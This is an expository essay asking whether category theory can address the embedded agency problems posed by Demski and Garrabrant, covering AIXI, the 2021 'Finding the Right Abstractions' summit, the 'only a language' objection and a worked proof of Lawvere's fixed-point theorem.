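# Can category theory solve the problems of embedded agency?

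## Embedded agency, category theory and the question in dispute

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or computer program that chooses actions, because its reasoning happens in hardware that obeys the same physics as its surroundings. Standard theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside the world, receives information from it and sends actions in. Embedded agency is the research problem of finding a theory that fits embedded agents. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how functions, processes and systems fit together into larger ones. Some category theorists have proposed that it could supply the missing concepts. A sceptic can answer that the problems are logical ones, which a change of mathematical language will not solve.

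Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the standard statement of the problem in *Embedded Agency*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when it did foundational mathematics for the safety of advanced AI. The paper is an informal survey of obstacles and gives no axioms. Much of the work on the subject appears on the online forum LessWrong, whose topic page, also titled *Embedded Agency*, likewise says that it is not yet a fully formalised research agenda. Nobody has fixed in advance what a solution must satisfy, so there is no agreed test for a claim to have solved the problem.

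### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. Alexei can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each button would do. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

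The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be generating what it receives and discards those that are inconsistent with the history so far. Each surviving program q gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then looks ahead to a final step. For each available action, it averages over the possible responses, assumes that it will choose as well as possible at the next step, averages again, and so on to the end. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

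Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, because no program can carry out the sum over all programs. AIXI's hypotheses therefore include neither AIXI nor any world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They add that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A Cartesian boundary is the assumed fixed line between agent and environment, which only set inputs and outputs cross.

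AIXI is both a contrast to embedded agents and a standard of success. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand embedded agents equally well. Their motive is partly practical, because they expect the dualistic picture to break down as AI systems become more capable. The LessWrong essay *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* makes a similar point about language models, whose effects on the world feed into later rounds of training.

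### Four difficulties for an agent inside its world

Emmy, Alexei's counterpart, lives in the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant name four ways her position differs from his and link each one to a research problem.

**Boundary.** Emmy has no fixed inputs and outputs. Ordinary optimisation takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the largest reward. Emmy has no such function. She has only a world, and her eventual choice is one of the facts about it. Suppose two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. When one deliberates, should it treat the other's choice as a fixed part of the environment or as something its own decision also settles?

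The research problem here is decision theory. An agent that knows it will not take action A gives A probability zero, so the probability of any outcome B given A is P(B and A)/P(A) = 0/0, which is undefined. One remedy is to have the agent occasionally pick actions at random, so that no action has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may be the wrong thing to learn. For example, if an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code, the interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would still refuse to hire a habitual thief.

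They also point out that such puzzles look easy from the outside because whoever writes down a decision problem has already done most of the work by dividing the world into a place for the agent and everything else.

**Size.** Emmy is smaller than her world. A complete description of it would have to include a complete description of her own memory, and she would have to store all of it in that memory. She therefore has to describe the world in terms of objects such as tables and chairs instead of particles, and she needs a way to switch to a finer description when the coarse one fails.

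Demski and Garrabrant call the research problem embedded world-models. The smaller agent loses a set of guarantees. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Most theorems about such reasoners assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set. A modest guarantee holds without this assumption. The reasoner's accumulated logarithmic prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h in the set by at most −log π(h), where π(h) is h's initial weight. But the reasoner's beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may get the causal structure of its world wrong. Knowing the laws of physics does not solve the problem for Emmy, because she cannot work out most of their consequences.

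**Self-reference.** Emmy can reason about herself and change herself. This raises the problem of robust delegation, which is how an agent can build or become a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals. A driver going to a new city plans the route and trusts a later self to handle the individual steps. An agent that designs a smarter successor must similarly trust a reasoner whose choices it cannot predict in detail.

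Demski and Garrabrant present the logical core of this difficulty elsewhere in the paper, under world-models. They describe a mapmaker who wants an accurate map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Every map the mapmaker could draw is then false, for much the same reason that "this sentence is not true" has no stable truth value. More memory would ease the difficulty of size, by letting Emmy store a finer model of a mountain, but it would not help the mapmaker, because the road depends on the map.

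**Parts.** Emmy is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her, and her thinking is made up of smaller processes that need not share her goals. An agent that builds houses may set up a subprogram to deal with the stairs. If that subprogram optimises only for stairs, the house may turn out worse.

Demski and Garrabrant call this problem subsystem alignment. It covers accidental cases as well as deliberate delegation, because a search through a rich enough space of programs can find programs that are themselves optimising for something. Of the four difficulties, this one looks like the most natural subject for a mathematics of composition, but a diagram of which part feeds into which does not by itself record what the parts aim at, which is the concern here.

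The four difficulties overlap. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which leave no clean boundary between her and the world. A formalism that deals with one difficulty may therefore help with another, or may depend on an unstated assumption that the other has already been solved.

### Category theory by way of typed programs

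A category is a collection of objects and of arrows (also known as morphisms) between them, with a rule for composing arrows. For example, the objects can be data types and the arrows can be computer programs, each with a type for its input and a type for its output. The program *length* takes a text and returns a whole number, which is written *length*: Text → Number. The program *even* takes a whole number and returns true or false, so it is an arrow from Number to Truth-value. For simplicity, we assume that every program finishes, and we count two programs as the same arrow if they always return the same output for the same input.

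The output type of *length* is the input type of *even*, so running *length* and then *even* gives an arrow from Text to Truth-value. Mathematicians write this arrow as *even* ∘ *length*, with the program that runs first on the right. A category has to obey two rules. The first is that grouping makes no difference in a chain of three programs, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. The second is that every object has an identity arrow, here the program that returns its input unchanged, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow the same. The definition doesn't specify what a text or a number is made of. Category theorists learn about an object from the arrows into and out of it, which is why one theorem can apply to programs, machines and proofs.

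Programs can also run side by side. Running *length* alongside *even* gives a program that takes a text and a number and returns a number and a truth value. A category with a well-behaved operation of this kind is a monoidal category. Wiring diagrams are a natural way to draw its composites, with boxes for arrows and wires for objects.

Programs can also copy their inputs, which not every monoidal category allows. The arrow that does the copying is called the diagonal map, and it sends an input a to the pair (a, a). If the wires stood for molecules in a chemical reaction, no such arrow would exist, because one molecule cannot go into two reactions at once. A category with products, which are objects of pairs such as "a text and a number", always has diagonal maps.

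Many programming languages also let a program take another program as its input. For this there has to be an object whose members are the programs from A to Y. Its name is Y^A, and the notation comes from counting: if A has three values and Y has two, there are 2³ = 8 functions from A to Y. The defining property is that a program with two inputs, X and A, and output Y corresponds to exactly one program that takes an X and returns a program from A to Y. Addition is an example. One can think of it as taking two numbers at once, or as taking the number 3 and returning the program "add 3". A category with products and with these function objects is a Cartesian closed category. (The adjective honours Descartes's coordinates, which are pairs of numbers. It has nothing to do with the Cartesian boundary, which honours his dualism.)

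A policy assigns an action to each situation, so it is an arrow from situations to actions. A function object turns that arrow into data that another arrow can take as input. An embedded agent needs something like this if it reads a description of another agent or of itself. Lawvere's diagonal argument, which is the sceptic's main mathematical argument, also uses function objects, along with copying.

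The last idea is the functor, a translation from one category to another that preserves structure. A compiler is a reasonable illustration. It sends each type in a programming language to a way of storing data in a machine, and each program to a machine routine. To be a functor, it must produce the same routine whether we compile two programs and join the results or join the programs and compile the whole: F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). It must also send identities to identities.

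Objects can also be whole systems that change over time, and the arrows then give an exact meaning to "model". Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a model as a map from a system onto a simpler one that respects the dynamics of both. For systems without inputs, this means that letting the large system take a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then letting the small system take a step. For example, a two-state system that flips between "even" and "odd" models a counter that runs from 0 to 59 and starts again, since each tick changes the parity, including the tick from 59 back to 0. If the counter runs from 0 to 60 instead, the model fails, because the tick from 60 back to 0 goes from even to even. This gives Emmy a small part of what she needs for her coarse descriptions. She can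 test whether a given simplification works, but she still has to find one.

### The two claims

The hopeful claim is that the difficulties of embedded agency come partly from poor choices of mathematical structure, which category theory can correct. The sceptical claim is that self-reference is a logical difficulty that arises in any formalism able to describe agents that reason about themselves.

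Several people have come close to claiming that category theory can solve the problems of embedded agency. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a page from a research centre for applied category theory, makes the mildest case, that the field has tools for building flexible abstractions and that many people in AI safety feel a need for new abstractions of agency and optimisation. Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, which records a meeting of the two communities in May 2021, goes further and asks which universal assumptions about truth, intelligence and control mathematicians could replace with structure so that the paradoxes "fall away". Wentworth (2019), in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, argues that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, though he offers this as an intuition without proof. By abstraction he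 means throwing away information, and he gives categories no special role. Mahadevan, in *Rethinking AI*, wants categories and functors as a new foundation for AI and machine learning in general, which is a different and broader aim.

In March 2026, a user called Moby-Dick (2026) started a thread titled *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* on a chat server for category theorists, asking for references. Jonty Male replied that research on the foundations of agency was drawing increasingly on applied category theory. This is evidence that researchers are using category theory, which is compatible with either claim.

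On the sceptical side, Demski and Garrabrant write that paradoxes of self-reference make it "in a certain sense impossible" for an agent's world-model to reflect the world accurately. They don't compare formalisms, so the claim about every adequate formalism goes further than theirs.

The two claims are compatible if "partly" means that category theory helps with boundary, size and parts but not with self-reference. They conflict only if the hopeful claim extends to self-reference, as Hirsh's remark about paradoxes suggests it might. Even then, much depends on what "inherits" means. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to win and can each predict the other better than chance, no pair of definite predictions is stable. The paradox goes away once each player chooses every move with probability one third, but the players have then given up definite moves to get consistency. A sceptic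 can accept that such trade-offs exist and still insist that every formalism has to make one. The dispute is then about whether category theory has to give up less than other formalisms.

### What would count as solving it

"Solve" can mean at least three things in this field, and a result that solves a problem in one sense may not help in another.

It can mean stating a difficulty precisely. Researchers generally assumed, without proof, that the most direct way to embed AIXI would fail. This method treats the agent's actions and percepts as one long sequence and predicts all of it with a single universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter studied it in the simplest environment they could, in which each percept merely repeats the action before it. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Those sequences have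 to be uncomputable, and it is not known whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one. They also showed that rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one restores learning in deterministic environments. This work did not produce a working embedded agent, but it replaced an informal assumption with a theorem whose limits are known.

Solving a problem can also mean proving that a solution exists. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agents themselves, so each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. For several such agents to learn about one another, each must give some positive probability to the universe they actually share, a condition called a grain of truth. The theory meets this condition with a reflective oracle,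 a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle may randomise its answers in borderline cases, which plays the same role as randomising in the rock-paper-scissors example, on a much larger scale. These results use Bayesian prediction and the theory of computation, so category theory already has a competitor in this sense of "solve".

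The most demanding meaning of "solve" is to provide a method that an agent could run. Reflective oracles partly meet this standard. One of them is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce successive guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though in general nobody can tell when a guess has become good enough. Wyeth and Hutter count this as a real advantage over AIXI, but they still consider the resulting agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation. Demski and Garrabrant do not ask for a runnable method. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose abstract model is meant to explain something, even if a programmer objects to its running time. But they add that what makes a model intractable sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. This concern applies to every proposal of this kind, categorical or not. AIXI,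 for example, cannot run because it is vastly bigger than its world, whereas an embedded agent is by definition smaller than its world.

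## The 2021 summit and the argument that added structure removes paradoxes

The hope that paradoxes would "fall away" came out of *Finding the Right Abstractions*, an online summit in May 2021 for AI safety researchers and applied category theorists. It grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute, according to Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the official recorder. Topos Institute called the match between the category theorists' tools and the safety researchers' needs a "hammer and nail situation". David Spivak, Topos's chief scientist, organised the summit with Andrew Critch and with Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. The participants met in a virtual room for three hours a day on six days, and heard lectures of 20 or 40 minutes with small-group discussions in between. Spivak (2021), in *Cultivating Strategies*, told them that the Long-Term Future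 Fund had given $50,000 for the summit.

### The lectures on agency

In his own lecture, Spivak attacked the utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Such a rule needs a space of possible outcomes, and Spivak asked where that space comes from. He thought it grows out of a person's dealings with parents, village and world, so a theory of agents should explain how the space forms before putting numbers on it. He proposed thinking of life and intelligence as the cultivation of strategies. Genes, for example, store strategies for survival, and genetics is itself a strategy for producing more of them. He admitted that he did not yet know what "cultivating strategies" meant mathematically and had no account of what drives it.

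John Baez argued that researchers should model agents as open systems. A Turing machine, the standard model of computation, starts with one input and then runs on its own, whereas a mobile phone constantly receives and sends signals. Baez thought organisms and intelligences were more like the phone.

Sophie Libkind's lecture came closer to addressing the boundary difficulty. She distinguished machines from resource sharers. Machines interact when someone wires the output of one to the input of another, much as two people interact by writing letters to each other. Resource sharers interact by changing something they have in common, as two people do when they fish the same lake. Libkind conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly as a machine does. If she is right, being a separate thing is a matter of degree, which suits Emmy better than a fixed boundary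 would.

David Jaz Myers spoke about a picture of the world he called local realism, in which there are many models that do not match, and the rules for handling their disagreements are part of the theory. In the simplest picture, by contrast, one model is literally correct. The mathematical tool for local realism is the sheaf, which records local pieces of information and the conditions under which they fit together, as regional maps fit together if they agree where they overlap.

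Among the other speakers, Wentworth defined abstraction as the information about a system that is still relevant far away from it. Toby St. Clere Smithe outlined a compositional version of active inference, a neuroscience theory that covers perception and action together. Stuart Armstrong connected a category of incomplete models to Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which are tables of an agent's options against its environment's. In the abstract of her talk, Valeria de Paiva asked how anyone knows that an abstraction is right.

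### Questions in place of tools

As Hirsh moved from group to group, he repeatedly saw a safety researcher pose a problem and somebody, often a category theorist, take apart its central concept. One researcher wanted to control AI to reduce existential risk. The category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat, a question that also appears in Spivak's lecture. Hirsh sympathised philosophically with the category theorists, but he could see why this frustrated people with urgent problems. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he did not hear the category theorists go on to offer tools.

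Engineers can answer the thermostat question without category theory, by intervening on different parts of the loop. If someone turns up the dial, the room gets warmer. If someone opens a window, the heating works harder and the temperature stays roughly where it was. Influence between the heater and the temperature runs in both directions, but only the temperature is kept near a target.

A conversation about truth made somewhat more progress. The category theorist began by saying that no model is true, and the safety researcher objected that some models, such as a flat earth, are totally wrong. The category theorist agreed that some models are strictly better than others, and added that some are better at certain things and worse at others. This replaces a yes-or-no property with an ordering, which is a simple kind of category with an arrow from model A to model B whenever B is at least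 as good. But the researcher still wanted to know how to build truthful AI, and the ordering doesn't help with that until somebody specifies what makes one model better than another.

### Three paradoxes and what handled them

Hirsh thought that the category theorists' questions were half of an old method. He argued that mathematicians have several times run into paradoxes because they assumed that some concept applied everywhere, and that they resolved these paradoxes by dropping the assumption and adding structure that served the same purpose. He hoped that the same method would work for truth, intelligence and control. His evidence was three episodes from the history of mathematics.

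Russell's paradox arises from early set theory's assumption that every condition picks out a set. Let R be the set picked out by the condition "is not a member of itself". If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If it is not a member, it meets the condition, so it is. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced the assumption with a list of permitted constructions, one of which picks out the members of an existing set A that meet a condition. With Russell's condition, this gives the set S of all members of A that are not members of themselves. The contradiction now arises only if S belongs to A, so S does not belong to A. Since A could be any set, no set contains everything.

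Added structure did remove the contradiction here, as Hirsh claims. But the structure was a list of axioms that Zermelo published in 1908, long before Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945. Category theorists rely on his axioms or something like them. The collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so they have to keep track of which categories are small enough to treat as objects. Russell's reasoning is still valid under Zermelo's axioms, but it now proves that there is no universal set rather than that set theory is inconsistent.

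**The Banach–Tarski paradox.** In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only rotations and shifts, into two balls of the original size. Moving a piece doesn't change its volume, so if every piece had a volume, one ball would have the same volume as two. Some of the pieces therefore have no volume. Measure theorists deal with this by stating, as part of the definition of a space, which of its subsets are measurable.

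Henri Lebesgue had already restricted volume to measurable sets in 1902, so the structure came before the paradox that Hirsh says it solved. The restriction also doesn't refute the Banach–Tarski theorem. Anyone who accepts the axiom of choice, which the proof uses, still has to accept that one ball can be divided and reassembled into two. The restriction only explains why this doesn't contradict the theory of volume. The example involves neither category theory nor self-reference, but it does fit the size difficulty. A list of measurable sets works like a list of the questions to which a reasoner will assign probabilities, and Emmy needs such a list because she cannot consider every question.

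**Gödel's theorems.** Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In its modern form, it shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has some sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Hirsh blames the assumption that every statement is either true or false, and recommends studying the structure of deductions instead. Many logicians do this, and category theory helps them because Cartesian closed categories describe systems in which proofs are typed programs.

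But dropping an assumption doesn't get rid of incompleteness, because it can only shorten the list of sentences that a system can prove. If the system could neither prove nor refute a sentence before, it can still do neither. Gödel is therefore Hirsh's weakest example. Unfortunately for the argument, it is also the one that looks most like Emmy's situation, because Gödel's sentence is about its own provability, just as the mapmaker's road depends on the map.

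### Applying the argument to agents

Hirsh has a better example among the summit's lectures. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, one starts with a given list of variables, such as rain, sprinkler and wet grass, and works out which of them cause which. In Garrabrant's finite factored sets, the way of dividing the world into variables is itself part of the structure. For example, one can describe the four possible outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 by the first digit and the second digit, or by the first digit and whether the two digits match. Either pair of variables determines the outcome, and nothing in the outcomes themselves makes one pair the correct choice.

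A factored set is a set together with one such description. Hirsh reports that this is enough to recover much of Pearl's work and to prove, from certain kinds of statistical data, that certain causal relationships exist. Here, replacing an assumption with structure led to new results. The definition needs only finite sets and partitions. Category theory adds a helpful comparison between a partition, which breaks a set into parts that add up to it (4 = 2 + 2), and a factorisation, which breaks it into factors that multiply to give it (4 = 2 × 2). The result is relevant to an agent that has to choose its own variables, but it does not address an agent that reasons about itself.

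The trouble with applying Hirsh's argument to self-reference is how much would be lost in the replacement. Set theorists could give up the universal set because the rest of mathematics hardly needed it. The corresponding restriction would let Emmy model only the parts of the world that don't depend on her model. The mapmaker could leave the road off the map without further trouble, but Emmy needs to predict her own later choices, the behaviour of a successor she designs and the moves of other agents who can read her source code, all of which may depend on what she predicts. The restriction would exclude most of what a theory of embedded agency is meant to cover.

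A better replacement would let her ask about herself and would give up something else. Reflective oracles do this by giving up definite answers in borderline cases. They show that Hirsh's strategy can work for self-reference, but their structure comes from the theory of computation. His argument gives no reason to expect category theory in particular to supply the structure that agents need.

### The objection that category theory is only a language

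If the results in these examples came from axioms, measurable sets and partitions, a sceptic may suspect that category theory only redescribes those results. Nicodemus (2023) raised a general version of this objection on a chat server for category theorists, in *Category theory is just a language*. He didn't hold the view, but he expected specialists in every field that category theorists enter to keep asking what the point was.

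Evan Washington explained the reasoning behind the objection, which is that restating a theory in a new language adds nothing if the two languages can express the same things. For example, one can formulate plane geometry with lines alone, or with points and lines, and prove essentially the same theorems, because points can be defined from lines. Washington replied that languages can be equivalent in one respect and differ in others. Programmers can compute the same functions in any of the usual programming languages, but they don't write everything in machine code. Baez compared the objection to saying that nobody needs boats because people can swim the English Channel. Owen Lynch said that a reformulation can also help a category theorist who doesn't know a subject to recognise it as an instance of something familiar.

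A reversible translation can make a problem easier to solve, but it doesn't change whether a solution exists. *Category Theory Without the Baggage*, Wentworth's introduction to the subject, describes a common way of solving problems: transform the problem into another form, solve it there and transform the answer back. If T is the transformation, f the original operation and f′ its counterpart in the new form, then f = T⁻¹ ∘ f′ ∘ T. For example, one can multiply two positive numbers by adding their logarithms and converting the result back. Adding is much easier than multiplying on paper, so people used tables of logarithms for centuries. But no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2, and this remains true in terms of logarithms, where it means that no fraction has a logarithm equal to half the logarithm of 2.

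The same goes for theories of agents. If a categorical theory and a conventional one can each translate the other's statements and proofs, then every impossibility theorem in the conventional theory has a counterpart in the categorical one, so no paradox has been removed. The new theory may still be useful, because it may make some awkward questions easy to ask. If a paradox does disappear, the two theories cannot be equivalent, and someone should be able to point to what the new one leaves out. In this argument, Hirsh doesn't distinguish between making questions easier to ask and removing paradoxes.

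Some changes of language do change what one can say. In Nicodemus's thread, Mike Stay gave the example of a field, which is a number system where one can divide by anything except zero. An algebraic theory may use only equations that hold for all values, so it cannot define fields, because it cannot require 0 and 1 to be different. A richer kind of theory can. Stay also noted that an arbitrary category has no built-in way to talk about pairs. His reply is the most promising one in the thread for the hopeful claim. A category theorist could choose a setting in which nobody can state the troublesome kind of self-reference, but would then have to show that useful self-reference remains.

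Matteo Capucci, playing devil's advocate, proposed a stricter standard for applied work. A new language should be used to say things nobody has said before, and those things should interest people who speak the old one. He thought little applied category theory, including his own, clearly met both conditions, and that more often it solved new problems that were not fashionable in the field concerned.

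Baez answered that applied category theory is largely about building tools, such as software that lets epidemiologists combine models of disease. One could write the combining step by hand for one kind of model, but the categorical version works for many kinds. Topos Institute's *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022) reports that a related method was in pilot use for malaria models at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. This is good evidence that category theory helps people assemble models from parts, but not that it helps with self-reference, because an epidemic model does not reason about itself.

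Cook's *The mythology of category theory* takes its title from a remark by Qiaochu Yuan, who considers category theory straightforwardly useful for some purposes in some fields but thinks that a mythology of "mostly wishful thinking and projection" has grown up around it. Cook describes the myth as the belief that category theory can deliver specific outputs without specific inputs. This is a fair warning about Hirsh's conclusion, which names the output (problems about truth, intelligence and control that are easier to work with) but leaves the input for others to find.

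Wentworth's introduction has an example much closer to embedded agency, which compares two descriptions of a pot of water. The microscopic one tracks every molecule, and the macroscopic one tracks only average velocity, temperature and chemical composition in small cells of space. The water can be boiled, stirred or salted in either description, and each microscopic state determines a macroscopic state. Wentworth uses this to introduce the natural transformation, a systematic way of getting from one functor to another that respects the arrows. The macroscopic description must meet the same condition as the parity model of a counter, with boiling in place of a tick. He says in the comments that he is interested in finding a map and its territory together inside one larger system. Emmy is in this position because her map is part of her territory.

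Wentworth was hopeful about the field but did not claim that it had already proved useful. In the discussion under his introduction, he complained that existing applications mostly formalise something in the language of category theory and then do little with it. He wrote that all uses so far had come "after the fact", which he wanted to change. One participant asked how to represent real abstractions, such as the Poisson equation, which describes both gravity and electric charge. He doubted that relationships between arrows could capture everything the equation means. Another defended category theory as a check on reasoning. When he could not express an idea in categorical form, he took this as a warning and often found a mistake. Such a check could help people trying to define agency, even if the definitions have to come from somewhere else.

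### After the summit

Hirsh ended his report by suggesting another summit, *Testing the Right Abstractions*, where people from both fields would apply some of these ideas and find out whether any of them worked. It is unclear whether such a meeting took place. Topos Institute's annual report of September 2022 does not list one, but it describes a five-day retreat with leaders in AI safety on how work on intelligence and cooperation could help keep AI from threatening human flourishing.

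A successor workshop in January 2023, *Finding the Right Abstractions for Healthy Systems*, brought together 24 researchers, mainly from applied category theory and AI safety (Di Lavore and Román, 2023, *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?*). The subject had moved from agency to health, in the sense of groups holding together and acting as wholes. Spivak (2023), in *Poly is an unreasonably effective abstraction; Might it relate to healthy systems?*, told the participants that they still lacked the right abstractions for thinking clearly about health. He presented a category of interfaces called Poly and concluded that it might or might not be useful.

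Di Lavore and Román say that category theory keeps claims accountable, because something either is an algebra for a given operad or is not. (An operad is a formal list of ways to plug parts together, and an algebra for it is a collection of things that plug together in those ways.) But they add that this is not enough, and that sharing goals with others kept them from getting lost in details. A proof can settle whether a definition fits the operad, but not whether it captures health or agency.

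A workshop on mathematical boundaries in April 2024 came closer to the exercise Hirsh had in mind. Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, roughly the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. That afternoon, a small group wrote down the key words and symbols he used and set out to go through the talk slowly to find out what he cared about. One member of the group came away convinced that Myers's double categorical systems theory is a natural abstraction for talking about boundaries, according to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024). This is one participant's judgement that the language fits its subject. To meet Capucci's standard, someone would have to use it to prove something new about boundaries that people outside category theory wanted to know.

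## Lawvere's theorem and the sceptical argument

The best evidence for the sceptical claim comes from category theory itself. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere 2006, first published in 1969) proves a theorem about Cartesian closed categories, and famous arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski seem to be special cases of it. In a commentary for the reprint, Lawvere wrote that he had wanted to demystify Gödel's and Tarski's results by deriving both from "some very simple algebra". The proof is short, and typed programs are enough to illustrate every step.

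### The theorem and its proof

An element of an object A is an arrow to A from an object that has exactly one element. For typed programs, an element is a value of type A. Let A be a type whose values are descriptions of agents, and let Y be a type of actions. A policy is then an arrow from A to Y, and the function object Y^A contains all the policies.

Let e be an arrow from A to Y^A, which assigns a policy to each description. We write e(p)(x) for the action that the agent with description p takes when it sees the description x. A description p names a policy f if e(p)(x) = f(x) for every x in A.

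**Lawvere's theorem.** If every arrow from A to Y has a name in A, then every arrow from Y to itself has a fixed point.

To prove this, we take any arrow t from Y to Y. We need to find an action y with t(y) = y. The definition of a function object lets us turn e into an arrow with two inputs, E(p, x) = e(p)(x). We can picture E as a table with a row for each agent and a column for each description the agent might see.

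Next, use the diagonal map to copy a description x into the pair (x, x), and feed the pair to E. The result, E(x, x), is what agent x does when it sees its own description, and these entries lie on the diagonal of the table. Finally, apply t. Copying, looking up the entry and applying t are all arrows, so running them in order gives an arrow from A to Y:

f(x) = t(E(x, x)).

By assumption, every arrow from A to Y has a name, so f has one. Call it p. The row for p agrees with f in every column:

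E(p, x) = t(E(x, x)) for every x in A.

One of those columns belongs to p itself. Setting x = p gives

E(p, p) = t(E(p, p)).

So E(p, p) is a fixed point of t, which completes the proof.

The contrapositive is the diagonal argument. If some arrow t from Y to Y has no fixed point, then no e can give every policy a name. The policy f constructed in the proof has no name.

The theorem still allows us to treat policies as data, because the function object Y^A exists in every Cartesian closed category. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, stresses that having a function object is different from having names for everything in it. Three descriptions and two actions give eight policies, and eight labels from some other set would name them all. But the names have to come from the set of descriptions, which the policies take as input. If we enlarge that set from three to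 eight to make room, the number of policies grows from 8 to 2⁸ = 256.

### Three agents and a missing policy

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai each read a description of an agent and then either help or refuse. The table records what each does.

| | Sees Ada's description | Sees Ben's description | Sees Cai's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | help | refuse | help |
| **Ben** | help | help | refuse |
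| **Cai** | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is help, help, refuse. Let t swap the two actions, so that it has no fixed point. The policy f therefore does the opposite of the diagonal, refusing when it sees Ada's or Ben's description and helping when it sees Cai's.

Nobody in the table follows this policy. Ada departs from it in the first column and Ben in the second. Cai agrees with it in the first two columns, but he refuses in the third, where the policy is to help.

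Adding a fourth agent, Dee, who follows the missing policy still leaves a policy missing. The agents can now see Dee's description too, so the table needs a fourth column, and Dee needs an entry in it. If she helps on seeing her own description, the new diagonal is help, help, refuse, help, and its opposite is refuse, refuse, help, refuse. Dee matches this new policy in the first three columns but differs from it in the fourth. If she refuses instead, the opposite policy helps there, so she still differs from it. Higuchi makes the same point with a table of zeros and ones, where each new row adds a diagonal entry that the opposite policy reverses.

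Counting would also have shown that three agents cannot cover eight policies. The diagonal argument is more useful where counting cannot answer the question. For example, the functions computed by programs that take a whole number and always return 0 or 1 can be paired off with the whole numbers, so a complete list of them exists. But Higuchi shows that no program that always answers can compute the entries of such a list. If one could, with F(n, m) as the value of the n-th function at m, then some program would also compute 1 − F(n, n). That function differs from the n-th function at n, for every n, so it would be missing from the list. This case is closer to Emmy's, because Emmy and her predictions are both computations.

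### Paradoxes and limits from the same table

Many well-known results fit this pattern. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) restates Lawvere's theorem for ordinary sets and functions, so that readers do not need category theory, and works through many examples. The table below lists five. A "formula with a gap" is a statement of arithmetic with one blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Logicians give each formula a code number so that arithmetic can refer to it.

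| Result | Row | Column | Entry | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | A set of numbers from a proposed list | A number | Whether the number is in the set | The list omits some set |
| Russell's paradox | A set | A set | Whether the column's set is a member of the row's | The sets that are not members of themselves do not form a set |
| Halting problem | A program | An input number | Whether the program halts on that input | No program gives every entry correctly |
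| Tarski's theorem | A formula with a gap | The code number of a formula | Whether the row's formula is true of that number | No formula of the theory defines truth for that theory |
| Gödel's first theorem | A formula with a gap | The code number of a formula | The sentence made by putting the number in the gap | Some sentence is provably equivalent to its own unprovability |

Cantor's, Russell's and Tarski's results come from swapping yes and no along the diagonal. For the halting problem, the opposite policy is a program that halts on input n if the table lists program n as running forever on input n, and runs forever otherwise. If some program computed the table, the opposite program would halt on its own number exactly when it did not halt.

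Gödel's theorem uses the positive half of Lawvere's. Here t turns a sentence P into the sentence "P has no proof", which refers to P by its code number. The function f looks up a diagonal entry and applies t. Arithmetic can express the operation of putting a number in a gap, so f corresponds to a formula and has a row in the table. There is therefore a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G has no proof". If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove G. (The same construction leads to Löb's theorem, which concerns how far a reasoner can trust its own proofs.)

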